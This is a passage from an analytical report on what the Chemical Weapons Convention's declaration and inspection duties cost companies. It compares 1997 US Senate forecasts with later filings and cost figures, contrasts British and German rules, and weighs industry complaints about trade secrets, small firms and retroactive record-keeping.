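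Both versions exaggerate the effect of the shift. A two-day visit still needs a briefing, a set of records and a cost report, so preparation does not shrink in proportion to the visit. The current average also still includes some Schedule 2 plants. The costs from 2000 are another reason for caution, because one Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 site spent only $6,000 on its inspection. That is roughly $12,000 at 2025 pay rates, about what the average plant now reports.

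Something else must therefore have lowered costs too. The Bureau of Export Administration had predicted that companies would spend less as they became familiar with inspections. This probably helped large companies with several sites, but a UDOC plant inspected once in decades has little chance to learn from its own experience. Plants have also avoided one task in the 1999 estimate, supplying information for a standing agreement between the government and the OPCW on how to inspect the site. Member states decided in 2011 that Schedule 2 plants need such agreements only case by case, and only two American facilities have ever had one.

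The mock inspections may also have been more elaborate than the real ones, or companies may now count fewer costs than those in the mock inspections did. The published averages don't show which of these explanations are right, but they do show that most of the fall had happened by 2009, when the adjusted average was about $14,300.

### What the government spends on each visit

The American government spends an average of $24,731 on each inspection, about twice as much as the plant. For 21 inspections, that comes to $519,351. The money covers the host team's salaries, travel and equipment, the testing of the inspectors' equipment, and the costs of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which had an official at the early inspections to guard against spying. Together, the plant and the government spend about $36,700 per inspection, not including the OPCW's own costs.

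The government's cost has fallen almost as steeply as the plants'. The 1999 forecast was $110,240 per inspection, or $4.4 million a year. By fiscal 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security had cut the size of its host teams and credited this with lowering the cost. The average per inspection reached a low of $15,686 in fiscal 2015, according to the bureau, and has risen since.

The number of visits affects the total cost at least as much. It rose from 11 to 21 in the years before fiscal 2009, which the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed to a new method that member states had agreed on for selecting plant sites. Decisions that member states make in The Hague can therefore raise costs for American industry even when no company has changed what it makes.

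## How did the forecasts made before US ratification turn out?

Nearly all the forecasts were too high. The opponents' largest forecast put the direct cost to American business at up to $200 million a year, while the latest official and company figures add up to about $460,000. Official forecasts were also too high, but by much less. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plant sites to declare, but the counts it has published since 2007 have never exceeded 745 filings a year.

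The forecasts come from the Senate debate over approving the treaty, which required a two-thirds majority. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force. Nine days before the vote, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on how the treaty would affect business. The chairman, Jesse Helms, and most of the witnesses opposed the treaty. No American company had yet hosted a real inspection, so even companies' own figures were forecasts.

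### How many would have to declare?

The earliest and highest count is in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a paper by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. The paper puts 200 to 300 American plants above the threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals, about 1,000 above it for Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 above it for discrete organic chemicals. The low ends of these estimates add up to 11,200. The office took the estimates from an interview with a consultant to the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and called them rough.

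By Helms's account, the official number then fell from 6,300 in October 1994 to 3,000 in May 1996 and 2,000 by the time of the hearing. He suspected the administration of lowering it to reassure the Senate. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, answered with a letter from a former Commerce Secretary and the head of the Small Business Administration. They wrote that closer analysis had found many companies below the thresholds, and that planned exemptions would exclude whole industries. Pillsbury Madison & Sutro's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's advice to clients after the vote, still gave the older government estimates of about 1,000 firms for Schedule 3 and 3,000 for UDOCs.

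Critics preferred the higher figures. Helms spoke of at least 3,000 businesses and possibly 8,000. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a short paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1996) counted over 7,700 production facilities that might fall under the rules. Neither explained the upper figure. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the hearing to expect about 2,000 plant sites. Biden carelessly gave the same number as companies, though one company can own dozens of sites.

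The department publishes counts of filings rather than of companies or sites. Every site that declares makes at least one filing, so the number of sites, and of companies that own them, can't exceed the number of filings. The highest count is 745, so Reinsch's forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2.7, Spring's by at least ten and the 1993 estimate by at least fifteen.

Most of the error was in the forecast for UDOCs. Biden expected 11 sites for Schedule 1, fewer than 35 for Schedule 2 and about 100 for Schedule 3. In the 2025 estimate, companies made 2, 64 and 86 filings respectively. Sites with Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals normally file twice a year, so there are perhaps half as many sites as filings. That makes the Schedule 2 forecast about right and the Schedule 3 forecast roughly double the estimated number of sites. For UDOCs, Biden expected as many as 1,800 companies, but there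 were 498 filings.

One number from the hearing was close to the later filing counts, and closer than any forecast from either side. By 1996, only 668 facilities had said, in reply to an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency questionnaire, that they would have new duties under the treaty. Helms used this figure to argue that the government had no basis for lowering its estimate, since it did not know whether another 5,583 facilities would have such duties. His objection was fair at the time, but given the later counts, most of the facilities that did not reply probably had nothing to declare. Plant closures since then explain little of the gap between the forecasts and the filings, because the count was already down to 728 by 2007. Some plants may also have failed to declare when they should have.

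### What would it cost?

Spring put the direct cost to business at up to $200 million a year and thought the indirect cost could run into billions, but gave no method for either estimate. At the hearing, the magazine publisher Steve Forbes said the new international bureaucracy might cost taxpayers the same sum. Kevin Kearns, whose business council opposed the treaty, put the cost to companies and taxpayers together at $50 million to $200 million. Since all three used the $200 million figure but for different payers, it probably did not come from a count of what companies would have to do.

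Spring's figure of $200 million is hard to reconcile with the reported costs. The department estimates that declarations cost companies $209,000 a year, and inspected plants report about $250,000. Even if an hour of company time really costs $150, plants spend twice what they report, and companies spend another 2,000 hours a year checking whether the rules cover them, the total is about $1.4 million, less than one per cent of Spring's figure.

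Kearns also warned that a single inspection could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000. Both figures appear in the Office of Technology Assessment paper, but for very different sites. One company reported the $10,000 figure after the first American practice inspection, held in February 1989 at a West Virginia plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The figure covered 100 hours of work, and industry representatives doubted that it would apply to real visits by foreign inspectors.

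The $500,000 came from a Defense Department estimate of $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex sites with classified or highly proprietary work, such as making materials for stealth aircraft. The office thought even these figures might be too high, partly because companies would buy covers for sensitive equipment only once and would get quicker with practice. Kearns left out the conditions and applied the range to companies in general.

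Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, told the committee in a letter that the same office had estimated $10,000 to $50,000 a visit. The $50,000 figure does not appear in the office's discussion of inspection costs, and may be $500,000 with a zero dropped. The mistaken range happens to fit what plants later reported much better than the office's actual range does.

Sterling Chemicals expected to spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 preparing for and completing one inspection, not counting duplicate samples. Its chief executive, Robert Roten, gave no breakdown. Even $200,000 is nearly twice the highest cost that any of the first seven inspected companies reported to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which was $107,000. In fiscal 2012, 2015 and 2018, all the inspected plants in the country together reported less than $165,000 a year, so no single plant can have reported $200,000 in those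 years.

Dixie Chemical, the small Texas company that called the declaration itself "not unduly burdensome", made a more careful estimate. Its vice president, Ralph Johnson, estimated a cost of up to about $50,000 a site based on visits by the Environmental Protection Agency, but admitted that the number was imperfect. Supporters of the treaty also thought environmental and workplace-safety inspections were the best available comparison, according to *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a summary of the debate by the Senate Republican Policy Committee (RPC).

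Johnson's figure was about four times the usual cost, but it was reasonable as an upper limit, since at least one of the first seven companies spent twice that figure. The comparison may have misled both sides because a treaty inspection has a narrower purpose and is typically short at a UDOC plant like Dixie's.

Ultramar was further off than the other companies. It expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on reporting for its three refineries, which is more than declarations and inspections now cost all American companies together. Paul Eisman, the senior vice president who signed the letter, wrote that the refineries would have to report at least seven chemicals: chlorine, sulfur, hydrogen, hydrogen chloride, sulfuric acid, ammonia and sodium hydroxide. None of them is on the treaty's schedules, and none contains carbon, so they can't be UDOCs either.

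Most of what a refinery makes does not count either. The treaty leaves out pure hydrocarbons, compounds of only carbon and hydrogen, to exclude oil refineries, as the Office of Technology Assessment had explained four years earlier. A refinery that also made more than 200 tonnes of some other organic chemical, such as an alcohol for blending into petrol, might still have had to declare. Even then, a UDOC form for each of the three refineries would cost about $900 a year at the Commerce Department's current rates. Eisman admitted that the company did not thoroughly understand the treaty. The letter is useful evidence that the rules looked confusing from outside, but not of how much compliance would cost.

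Helms also cited companies' internal reviews of what the forms would cost. Two small UDOC producers expected to spend $1,500 to $2,000, at least five times the department's current estimate for one UDOC form. Those figures are believable for a first year, when companies had to learn the rules and declare several past years at once. A large diversified company expected to spend $250,000, which is harder to explain. Some chemical companies had more than 150 production sites, but 150 declarations at $300 each would cost only $45,000.

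### The supporters' case

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of the country's chemical production capacity, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. Its president, Frederick Webber, told the hearing that the association had tested the forms and found them manageable. Sterling's J. Virgil Waggoner signed the board's letter of support, even though Roten's letter warned of heavy costs. The letters don't quite contradict each other, because the board claimed that the benefits outweighed the costs, not that the costs would be small.

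Opponents replied that large companies could absorb paperwork that would hurt smaller competitors. A third of the association's members had annual sales below $100 million, but thousands of small firms were not members. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represented many of them, had raised concerns in September 1996. But in a March 1997 letter, quoted by a senator in the Congressional Record (1997), it concluded that its members would probably not have to report and so would not be affected.

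Kearns called this irrelevant, because the federation mostly represented businesses such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies that do not handle chemicals. Both were probably right. The federation had good reason to stop worrying about its own members, but its conclusion did not show what a manufacturer with 200 employees would face.

Supporters also argued that staying out would cost the industry more than joining. Three years after the treaty came into force, treaty members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. In 1996 the association said that this put $600 million a year of American exports at risk. In March 1997 it lowered its export estimate to at most $227 million. The RPC pointed out that this was about 0.38 per cent of all American chemical exports.

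Webber told the hearing that $500 million to $600 million was the right figure for exports and imports combined, and that the association had been wrong to describe it as exports alone. Eight days later, according to the Congressional Record, a senator who supported the treaty still described $600 million a year as a loss from the industry's export business.

The RPC paper also argued that American producers could replace most of the lost imports and might even gain from doing so. Helms said that one pesticide, Amiton, made up more than half of the $227 million and went mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty, so those sales were not at risk. Webber could not confirm this and promised an analysis, which was not available when the committee printed the record.

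Nobody can test the trade forecast, because the United States joined the convention. But even the critics' figure supports the association's conclusion. At an illustrative profit rate of only 1 per cent, losing $227 million of sales would cost exporters about $2.3 million a year, five times what declarations and inspections now cost. Taking out half for Amiton would still leave about $1.1 million. However, the benefit and the burden fell on different companies. Dixie made no Schedule 2 chemicals, so it had no such exports to protect, but it still had to worry about an inspection.

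### The scorecard

The table compares the forecasts with later figures. It does not adjust for inflation; doing so would make the cost forecasts look less accurate. "Highest published" means the $107,000 that one of the first seven companies reported.

| Source | Forecast | Kind of evidence | Later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | At least 11,200 plants | Official estimate | At most 745 sites, judging by filings | At least 15 times too high |
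| Helms | 3,000 to 8,000 businesses affected | Advocate's forecast | At most 745 companies declaring, judging by filings | At least 4 to 10 times too high, if "affected" means declaring |
| Spring | Over 7,700 facilities | Advocate's forecast | At most 745 sites, judging by filings | At least 10 times too high |
| Commerce Department | About 2,000 plant sites | Official forecast | At most 745 sites, judging by filings | At least 2.7 times too high |
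| Spring | Up to $200 million a year | Advocate's forecast | About $460,000 (official estimate for forms, company reports for inspections) | Over 400 times too high |
| Kearns | $10,000 to $500,000 an inspection | Advocate's forecast | $6,000 to $107,000 at first; yearly averages of $7,017 to $11,928 since (company reports) | Low end about right; high end nearly 5 times the highest published |
| Sterling | $200,000 to $300,000 an inspection | Company's forecast | As for Kearns | About 2 to 3 times the highest published |
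| Dixie | Up to $50,000 an inspection | Company's forecast | As for Kearns | Reasonable as a limit; 4 times the latest average |
| Ultramar | Up to $500,000 a year for three refineries | Company's forecast | Nothing, or about $900 if each files a UDOC form (official estimate) | Over 500 times too high |
| Chemical Manufacturers Association | $600 million of yearly trade at risk | Advocate's forecast | None, because the country joined | Untestable |
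| National Federation of Independent Business | Members not affected | Advocate's forecast | No count by size of business | Probably right |

These results leave out any spending that plants did not report, and nobody has estimated the cost of lost trade secrets, which worried Johnson more than the cost of the visit. The results also leave out companies that checked their products and had nothing to declare. If Helms meant to include those companies, his figure of 3,000 businesses was plausible.

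Some of these companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling. The bureau's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) reports that it processed 338 requests about particular chemicals between 2000 and early 2006. That count excludes companies that worked out the answer themselves or paid a lawyer to do it.

Uncertainty about the rules could be expensive even for a company with nothing to declare. Wayne Spears, who owned a California firm that made plastic pipe fittings, told the hearing that he was holding back an expansion that would have created 200 to 300 jobs, because he did not know what the treaty would require. Later in the hearing, Biden said that the firm would not face inspections and offered to write to Spears, who had already left. If the expansion was delayed, the firm could easily have lost more money than any form or inspection would have cost, but no declaration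 or cost report would include that loss.

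## What is known about the burden on European companies?

British and German official documents explain in detail what the treaty requires of companies but contain very little about the cost. The British government's annual reports to Parliament on the treaty do not estimate industry's hours or expenses, and the German government's bills of 1994 and 2023 give no cost for companies. In November 1995, before the treaty came into force, a British minister told MPs that early assessments had put the cost to industry as high as £8 million (Hansard, 1995). He did not say what period or how many companies this figure covered.

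### Who declares in Britain

In 2025, 66 British organisations declared UDOC production and nine declared Schedule 2 chemicals, according to the latest annual report from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The table compares that year with 2006, using a previous report in the same series, the UK government's *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007).

| | 2006 | 2025 |
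|---|---|---|
| Organisations declaring Schedule 1 chemicals | 2 | 1 |
| Organisations declaring Schedule 2 chemicals | 14 | 9 |
| Organisations declaring Schedule 3 chemicals | 10 | 0 |
| Organisations declaring UDOCs | 134 | 66 |
| Organisations reporting smaller amounts of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals | 285 | 253 |
| Inspections of Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and UDOC sites | 8 | 3 |
| Other inspections | 3 | 2 |

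Both reports count organisations, so a company with several plant sites probably appears only once in each table row. The number of organisations declaring UDOCs has halved. The thresholds did not change, so the most likely reasons are plant closures, lower output and mergers. None of these makes the form quicker to complete for a company that still has to file it.

In the British system, the 253 organisations that handle too little to reach the treaty's thresholds outnumber those above them by more than three to one. They still have to report because Britain asks about any quantity when it compiles its national totals. If the American ink maker used half a tonne of thiodiglycol a year, all bought from a domestic supplier, it would have nothing to declare, since the threshold is one tonne. A British competitor using the same amount would have to report it. The annual report does not record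 how long the 253 organisations' returns take.

British companies also have to forecast early. The government sent the OPCW its Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 on 23 September 2025, more than five weeks before the treaty's deadline, so companies had to predict their 2026 activity more than three months before the year began.

### Licences for Schedule 1 chemicals

Britain requires a licence to make, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical, with limited exemptions. The treaty is less strict. Its 100-gram threshold exempts laboratories that make smaller amounts for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, according to an explanatory report by the Swiss government. The same threshold applies to American sites.

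In the 1995 debate, the MP Tam Dalyell passed on a warning from the Royal Society of Chemistry that the licences could constrain research, because extremely toxic substances are sometimes extremely precise research tools. Phillip Oppenheim, the trade minister in charge of the bill, replied that the treaty limits each country to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, whoever holds them. He saw no honest way other than licensing to make sure that Britain stayed under the limit. Oppenheim was also his department's minister for deregulation, and he admitted that this put him in a strange position.

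By 2006 the government had eased the rules for the smallest users with an open licence, which let registered organisations make, hold or use up to five grams a year in total without applying for an individual licence. That year 27 organisations relied on the open licence, and the government issued 15 individual licences. The numbers for 2009 were 24 and 14, according to the Department of Energy & Climate Change's *Annual Report for 2009 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2010). In 2025, 11 organisations held individual licences, two of them for production. Licence holders must report what they make and use each year, but this extra duty affects a few dozen organisations at most.

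### Hosting inspectors

Britain received five inspections in 2025, three at UDOC sites and two at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. The number varies a lot from year to year. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) lists nine inspections in industry, three of them at Schedule 2 sites.

Inspectors made 13 visits to British UDOC sites from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the average organisation declaring UDOCs would receive a visit about every 16 years. That is twice the worldwide rate per UDOC site, but the rate per British site must be lower than the rate per organisation, because some organisations own several sites.

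The annual reports contain no complaints about the effort involved. They say the OPCW praised the "first-class co-operation" of every site in 2024 and 2025. This shows that the sites did what inspectors needed, but not how much work it took. The 2006 report describes a problem at one Schedule 2 site, which did not have enough records to show conclusively what had happened to the chemicals it made. Nobody suspected a diversion to weapons, but the government decided to remind companies of their duties.

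The best description of the work of hosting an inspection is in the Department of Trade and Industry's *An Inspector Calls!* (2001), a guide for companies. A team usually has about four inspectors, who split into no more than two groups. Someone from the site must accompany them whenever they leave their room. The company should also provide a lockable office, a space with power and running water for chemical analysis, a separate room for the government's escorts and, if possible, meals. If the inspectors want samples, the site's staff take them. Sampling took place at one British UDOC site in 2024 and one in 2025.

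These rules make it possible to put a rough ceiling on the time spent escorting inspectors. If one employee stays with each group for the longest time the treaty allows, a UDOC visit takes 2 × 24 = 48 hours of escorting and a Schedule 2 visit takes 2 × 96 = 192. For the nine industrial inspections in 2024, that gives

(3 × 192) + (6 × 48) = 864 hours

for the whole country, and for the three in 2025 it gives 144. The real numbers were probably much lower, because inspectors seldom work around the clock. On the other hand, this calculation leaves out preparation, the opening briefing and the time of staff whom inspectors interview. It is an inference from the rules, and comparing it with the total costs that American plants report would be misleading.

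Countries also differ in who pays for inspections. The British national authority may refund what a company spends on rooms and facilities for the visit. The German federal government's bill to implement the treaty, *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994), makes the company pay its own costs unless the OPCW refunds them. The bill also lets inspectors on routine visits enter only during normal business hours, a limit that the American authorities rejected.

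The British guide mentions no duty like the American one to report the cost of an inspection, and the British reports to Parliament contain no average to compare with the American average.

### More records in Germany

Germany has tried to make inspections easier by requiring more record-keeping beforehand. Its large chemical industry makes it one of the countries the OPCW inspects most often. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023) contained the new duties. It became law on 27 February 2024, according to the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2024) in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the official gazette.

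A company that declares Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals must record every movement of them through the facility, along with movements of the substances immediately before and after them in the process. At the end of each year, it must draw up a balance of these movements and its remaining stocks. It keeps the records for five years, as an American company does. The government wants the balances ready when inspectors arrive, because inspections come at short notice.

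The German government expected no quantifiable extra cost to business, arguing that easier inspections would make up for the additional effort. It did not estimate how many hours companies would spend or save. A company has to prepare a balance every year, but at the worldwide rate for Schedule 2 sites it would be inspected only once every five or six years, though German sites may be inspected more often. The government's argument is believable for a company whose inventory software can produce the balance automatically, but much less so for one that has to compile it by hand.

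The law also requires importers and exporters to help explain mismatches between German trade figures and those of other countries. Companies had largely been doing this voluntarily, so the government expected little extra work and small additional costs for individual firms.

German officials discussed the risk of excessive effort with the VCI, the country's chemical industry association, while drafting the bill. The bill does not set out the VCI's position, but it limits one new duty, explicitly to spare the industry. Companies must report stolen scheduled chemicals to the police, but not ordinary shrinkage or rounding errors in their stock figures.

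Rules differ elsewhere in Europe. Austrian law, in the version on the legal database JUSLINE, requires companies to report making, buying or storing more than ten tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals a year. The shampoo maker that has nothing to declare in the United States for its triethanolamine would have to report buying 11 tonnes of it in Austria. Swiss companies report the actual amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals they import and export, according to guidance from Labor Spiez, a government laboratory. When Switzerland consulted on its rules, the industry association scienceindustries (2021) pointed out that companies cannot always name the country where a chemical will end up.

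Because duties vary this much, a measurement from one European country would be a poor guide to the others.

### The British forecast and the standard cost model

The £8 million was an official forecast, and the government already considered it too high when Oppenheim mentioned it. His department had since simplified what he called "incredibly difficult and complicated forms", and he expected significant savings but did not give a new figure.

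The £8 million figure is hard to interpret partly because it is a single number, which could be a yearly cost or mostly the cost of getting started. The compliance cost assessments that British departments prepared at the time had to separate recurring costs from one-off costs, and to show both for a typical business and for all affected businesses, according to Hansard (1996).

Britain later adopted a more systematic method, the standard cost model, which the Netherlands had developed. It divides a rule into the tasks that a company has to carry out and calculates

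cost = time per task × hourly wage × number of companies × times per year.

The UK government's *Technical annex*, which explains how the government is measuring its current attempt to cut paperwork by a quarter, contains a good example. New guidance on pension rules should save some pension schemes 40 hours of an actuary's time at £300 an hour. There are about 5,000 schemes. The government assumes that the old rules affected 85 per cent of them, that half of those will seek confirmation from an actuary and that 90 per cent of that half will benefit from the guidance:

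5,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 × £300 = about £23 million.

The schemes save this money only in 2026 and 2027, so the annex spreads it over a longer period and counts it as about £6 million a year.

The American estimates are mainly in hours and cover one set of forms at a time, while the British programme aims to estimate a national total in pounds. The British programme also uses different pay rates for different kinds of work. The annex values a company director's time at £31.27 an hour and an actuary's at £300, while the US Commerce Department applies one federal salary to everyone who works on a chemical declaration. The British method therefore reflects specialist work better, but its results, like the American ones, depend on assumptions about how long the work takes.

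The £8 million is not believable as the yearly cost of filling in forms. At £50 an hour, a generous rate for 1995, it would pay for 160,000 hours of work. At most 154 organisations made declarations in 1997, so each would have needed more than 1,000 hours, over half of one person's working year.

The forecast was probably based on many more companies, or included the costs of inspections and of setting up new systems. The government had sent industry over 2,500 copies of its consultation paper, according to a written answer in Hansard (1995). Spread over 2,500 companies, the cost would be £3,200 each, which is plausible for a first year.

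According to a minister's summary, the consultation brought only 33 replies, 15 of them from trade organisations answering for their members, and most supported the government's approach. The low response is weak evidence about cost. An opposition MP told the same 1995 debate that the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, had also warned that ratifying too late would seriously harm British companies' trade in chemicals.

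Even a fairly expensive declaration would be hard to see in national figures. The *Technical annex* estimates the yearly administrative burden of British regulation at £22.4 billion, excluding taxes and building safety. If each of the roughly 350 organisations that the national authority deals with spent an illustrative £1,000 a year on declarations, the total would be £350,000, less than 0.002 per cent of that burden. In Germany, the Cologne economic research institute IW (2026) names two EU laws as important sources of regulation for the chemical industry: REACH, on registering chemicals, and CLP, on classifying and labelling them.

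## What have companies complained about, and which complaints held up?

Companies were right that rules differed too much between countries and that some of the first American requirements were unclear or hard to meet. Small firms do carry a heavier burden for their size, but the costs are modest. The most serious fear was that inspectors would steal trade secrets. There is little evidence that this has happened, although a careful theft would be hard to detect.

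### Trade secrets

At the 1997 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical explained why a small company might lose more from an inspection than a giant one. Dixie makes specialty chemicals in batches, switching its equipment from one product to another, and output ranges from a few thousand to a few million pounds a year. The company developed each process itself and does not license it. Johnson argued that an inspector watching a reactor would learn the ingredients, catalyst, temperature, pressure and reaction time, and that Dixie would then permanently lose its advantage in that product.

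A commodity producer makes one chemical continuously in equipment built for it. It and its rivals can usually buy the process from an engineering company, so they compete on plant size, location and raw material prices. An inspector would learn little that rivals could not already buy. Johnson's examples were ethylene, propylene and polyethylene, which are exempt from declaration because they are hydrocarbons or polymers, but the contrast also holds for a commodity that is subject to declaration, such as methanol.

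Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who opposed the treaty, presented some evidence at the same hearing. In trial inspections at two industrial chemical plants, investigators analysed samples for traces of production. At one plant, they could still detect a batch three weeks after production ended. At the other, soil and water samples from outside the buildings revealed the product and some of the chemicals used to make it.

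So a sample can reveal part of a recipe, but it is less clear that a routine inspection would. Bailey was mainly worried about challenge inspections, which a member state can request if it suspects a violation. Negotiators had limited which compounds inspectors could look for, but Bailey replied that a spy could analyse the residue left in the instruments or secretly wipe a surface with a handkerchief. To prevent anyone from analysing the residue, a plant would have to buy and keep the exposed instrument parts at about $15,000 a visit, which is more than American plants now report spending on an entire inspection.

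Supporters answered that the industry had helped to write the protections. Frederick Webber of the Chemical Manufacturers Association told the committee that protecting trade secrets had been the association's top priority in the negotiations and that the association had tested the inspection procedures repeatedly. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department promised to allow no "fishing expeditions" and to turn away unsuitable inspectors. By September 2000 the United States had blocked Cuban and Iranian inspectors from its plants, according to Brock.

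Brock's testimony for the General Accounting Office also contained the first evidence from real inspections. Officials at the first seven inspected companies believed they had protected their secrets and still satisfied the inspectors. One company moved barrels of unrelated chemicals to a storeroom that the inspectors would not enter. Another covered the sections of pipe that identified unrelated chemicals, and a third covered its procedure manuals. One made sure that every screen in the control room showed harmless information before letting the inspectors in. Some companies wrote summary sheets for the inspectors because the raw production data would have revealed too much.

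Companies' confidential information has some legal protection. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW. The OPCW can waive the immunity of anyone who commits a serious breach, exposing them to prosecution. American law exempts confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests, and officials who deliberately disclose it can go to prison.

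Seven companies are a small sample, about 2 per cent of the more than 300 that Brock thought the treaty directly affected. None of them was inspected as a UDOC site, so their experience is weak evidence of how a plant like Dixie's would cope. The first visit had taken place only four months earlier, too soon for a competitor to have done much with a stolen process. The finding also rests on what the companies believed, and a company may never find out that a competent spy has stolen a secret.

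*The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2007 position paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), likewise reports no major problems with how the OPCW had protected business information. The council's members represented about 80 per cent of world chemical production. It agreed with Johnson that secrecy matters especially to specialty companies, and added that modern control rooms make secrecy harder to keep because their screens are designed to display sensitive data.

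At that time the OPCW had only recently begun to inspect UDOC plants. Eleven years later, *Statement by René van Sloten on Behalf of Marco Mensink* (van Sloten, 2018) gave the council's view to a conference of member states. Van Sloten, an executive director at the European industry association Cefic, described the routine system as largely effective and efficient after more than 3,600 inspections, and did not mention trade secrets. An association that knew of a serious leak would have had strong reason to raise it there, though a company might have been too embarrassed to tell its association about one.

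Johnson was therefore right about who has the most to lose, but his forecast that the loss was "highly probable" looks wrong, partly because inspectors don't need the recipe to check a UDOC declaration. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports should be enough to confirm that output is within the declared range. The bureau advises plants to plan a tour route that avoids sensitive areas, and the records stay on site unless the company agrees otherwise.

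Inspectors also have to see the plant to confirm that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, so some risk remains. It is probably greatest at plants like Dixie's, whose equipment can switch between complicated products, because that flexibility is the reason the treaty covers UDOCs.

### Reputation

Many companies worried that neighbours would be alarmed to learn that a local plant handled a possible weapons ingredient. One industry official told the General Accounting Office that the worst case would be a minor technical error followed by a headline saying the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection. None of the companies Brock's team spoke to reported any bad publicity.

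One company whose neighbours already objected to living near its plant kept quiet about its inspection. Another told the public in advance because it thought hiding the visit would do more damage. Federal officials accepted both choices.

This evidence is limited. If a company keeps its inspection quiet, the lack of headlines shows only that the inspection stayed secret. The companies that spoke openly provide better evidence, but there were few of them, and none had experienced the official's worst case. Such a headline is less likely because inspectors don't pass or fail companies and mostly ask for corrections to paperwork, but a local newspaper might still report those corrections as a failure.

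Sterling Chemicals' chief executive told the Senate committee that environmental and workplace-safety officials might join an inspection and cite the company for unrelated violations. Brock's testimony mentions no such case. It lists escorts from the Commerce and Defense departments and an FBI official, but nobody from the environmental or safety agencies.

By 2016 the industry's concern had moved from individual plants to its general image. Cal Dooley headed the American Chemistry Council, formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association. In *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, he complained that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety could imply that the industry was fundamentally unsafe, and that other international bodies already did this work. His complaints were about the OPCW's wider ambitions, not declarations or inspections.

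### Small firms

Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, quoted former Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on why large companies did not mind the treaty. Rumsfeld argued that they have the staff to deal with bureaucracies, and that bureaucracy is a barrier to smaller competitors without such staff.

The complaint that compliance is a heavier burden on small companies, relative to their size, is basically sound. A UDOC form takes about as long to fill in at a company with 200 employees as at one with 5,000, and an inspection requires an escort and a briefing at either. Suppose each company has one plant site and spends the reported average of $11,928 on an inspection. That costs the smaller company about $60 per employee and the larger one about $2.40. The smaller company may also have to pay a consultant for advice that the larger one gets from its own lawyers.

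The sums are still small. The average UDOC site is inspected once every 32 years, so an $11,928 inspection works out to about $370 a year. The yearly form adds an officially estimated $300, for a total of about $670 a year, or less than $3.50 per employee for a company of Dixie's size. But a small company pays for the whole inspection in one year, and for a few days it has to do without the people who normally run the plant.

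Supporters replied that the thresholds would keep most small firms out. Joseph Biden told the hearing that he did not know of many "mom-and-pop businesses" that made 200 tonnes of chemicals a year. He was right about the smallest firms, but tonnage is a poor guide to the size of a company. Johnson said that output of a single specialty product can be several times 200 tonnes (about 440,000 pounds), and the threshold applies to a site's combined output of UDOCs. Dixie, which had 200 employees, expected to exceed it.

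Webber's reassurance was weaker. He told the committee that only about 200 facilities would have to both report and accept inspections, and that most of them belonged to his association. He was probably leaving out UDOC plants, which the OPCW could not inspect until the treaty had been in force for three years. Nearly every site that declares UDOCs is large enough for the OPCW to inspect, and American companies now make about 500 UDOC filings a year.

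Nobody has established how many of the affected companies are small. In its 1999 analysis, the Bureau of Export Administration expected most of them to be "substantial businesses" because they had to exceed the thresholds, but it admitted it had no count. The official definition of small was also generous, covering makers of industrial organic chemicals with up to 1,000 employees. The bureau asked small firms for their views, but none of the comments it received addressed its small-business analysis.

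### Unclear and backdated duties

The same bureau did receive about 400 comments on the rest of its proposed rule, from 18 respondents. They averaged about 22 comments each, so they had read the proposal closely. They were few compared with the roughly 2,000 companies the bureau expected to regulate, although one trade association can speak for many companies.

The most striking complaint was about old records. The first declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals had to cover 1994, 1995 and 1996, the three years before the treaty came into force. But Congress did not pass the law implementing the treaty until October 1998, and the bureau issued its rule at the end of December 1999. Companies had to report on activities from as much as six years earlier, when no American law required them to keep track.

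Four respondents commented on this demand, and one cited a Supreme Court decision that such rules cannot apply retroactively unless a statute clearly allows it. The bureau answered that its rule was not retroactive, because asking about a past activity does not change whether that activity was legal. It did accept the practical difficulty, and said a company would not break the rule if it had never collected the information, discarded it in the normal course of business, or lost track of it through a change of ownership.

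The respondents therefore lost the legal argument but got much of what they needed. Only companies that had kept good records had to do the work. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration) removed the initial declarations as outdated, which ended the problem for later entrants.

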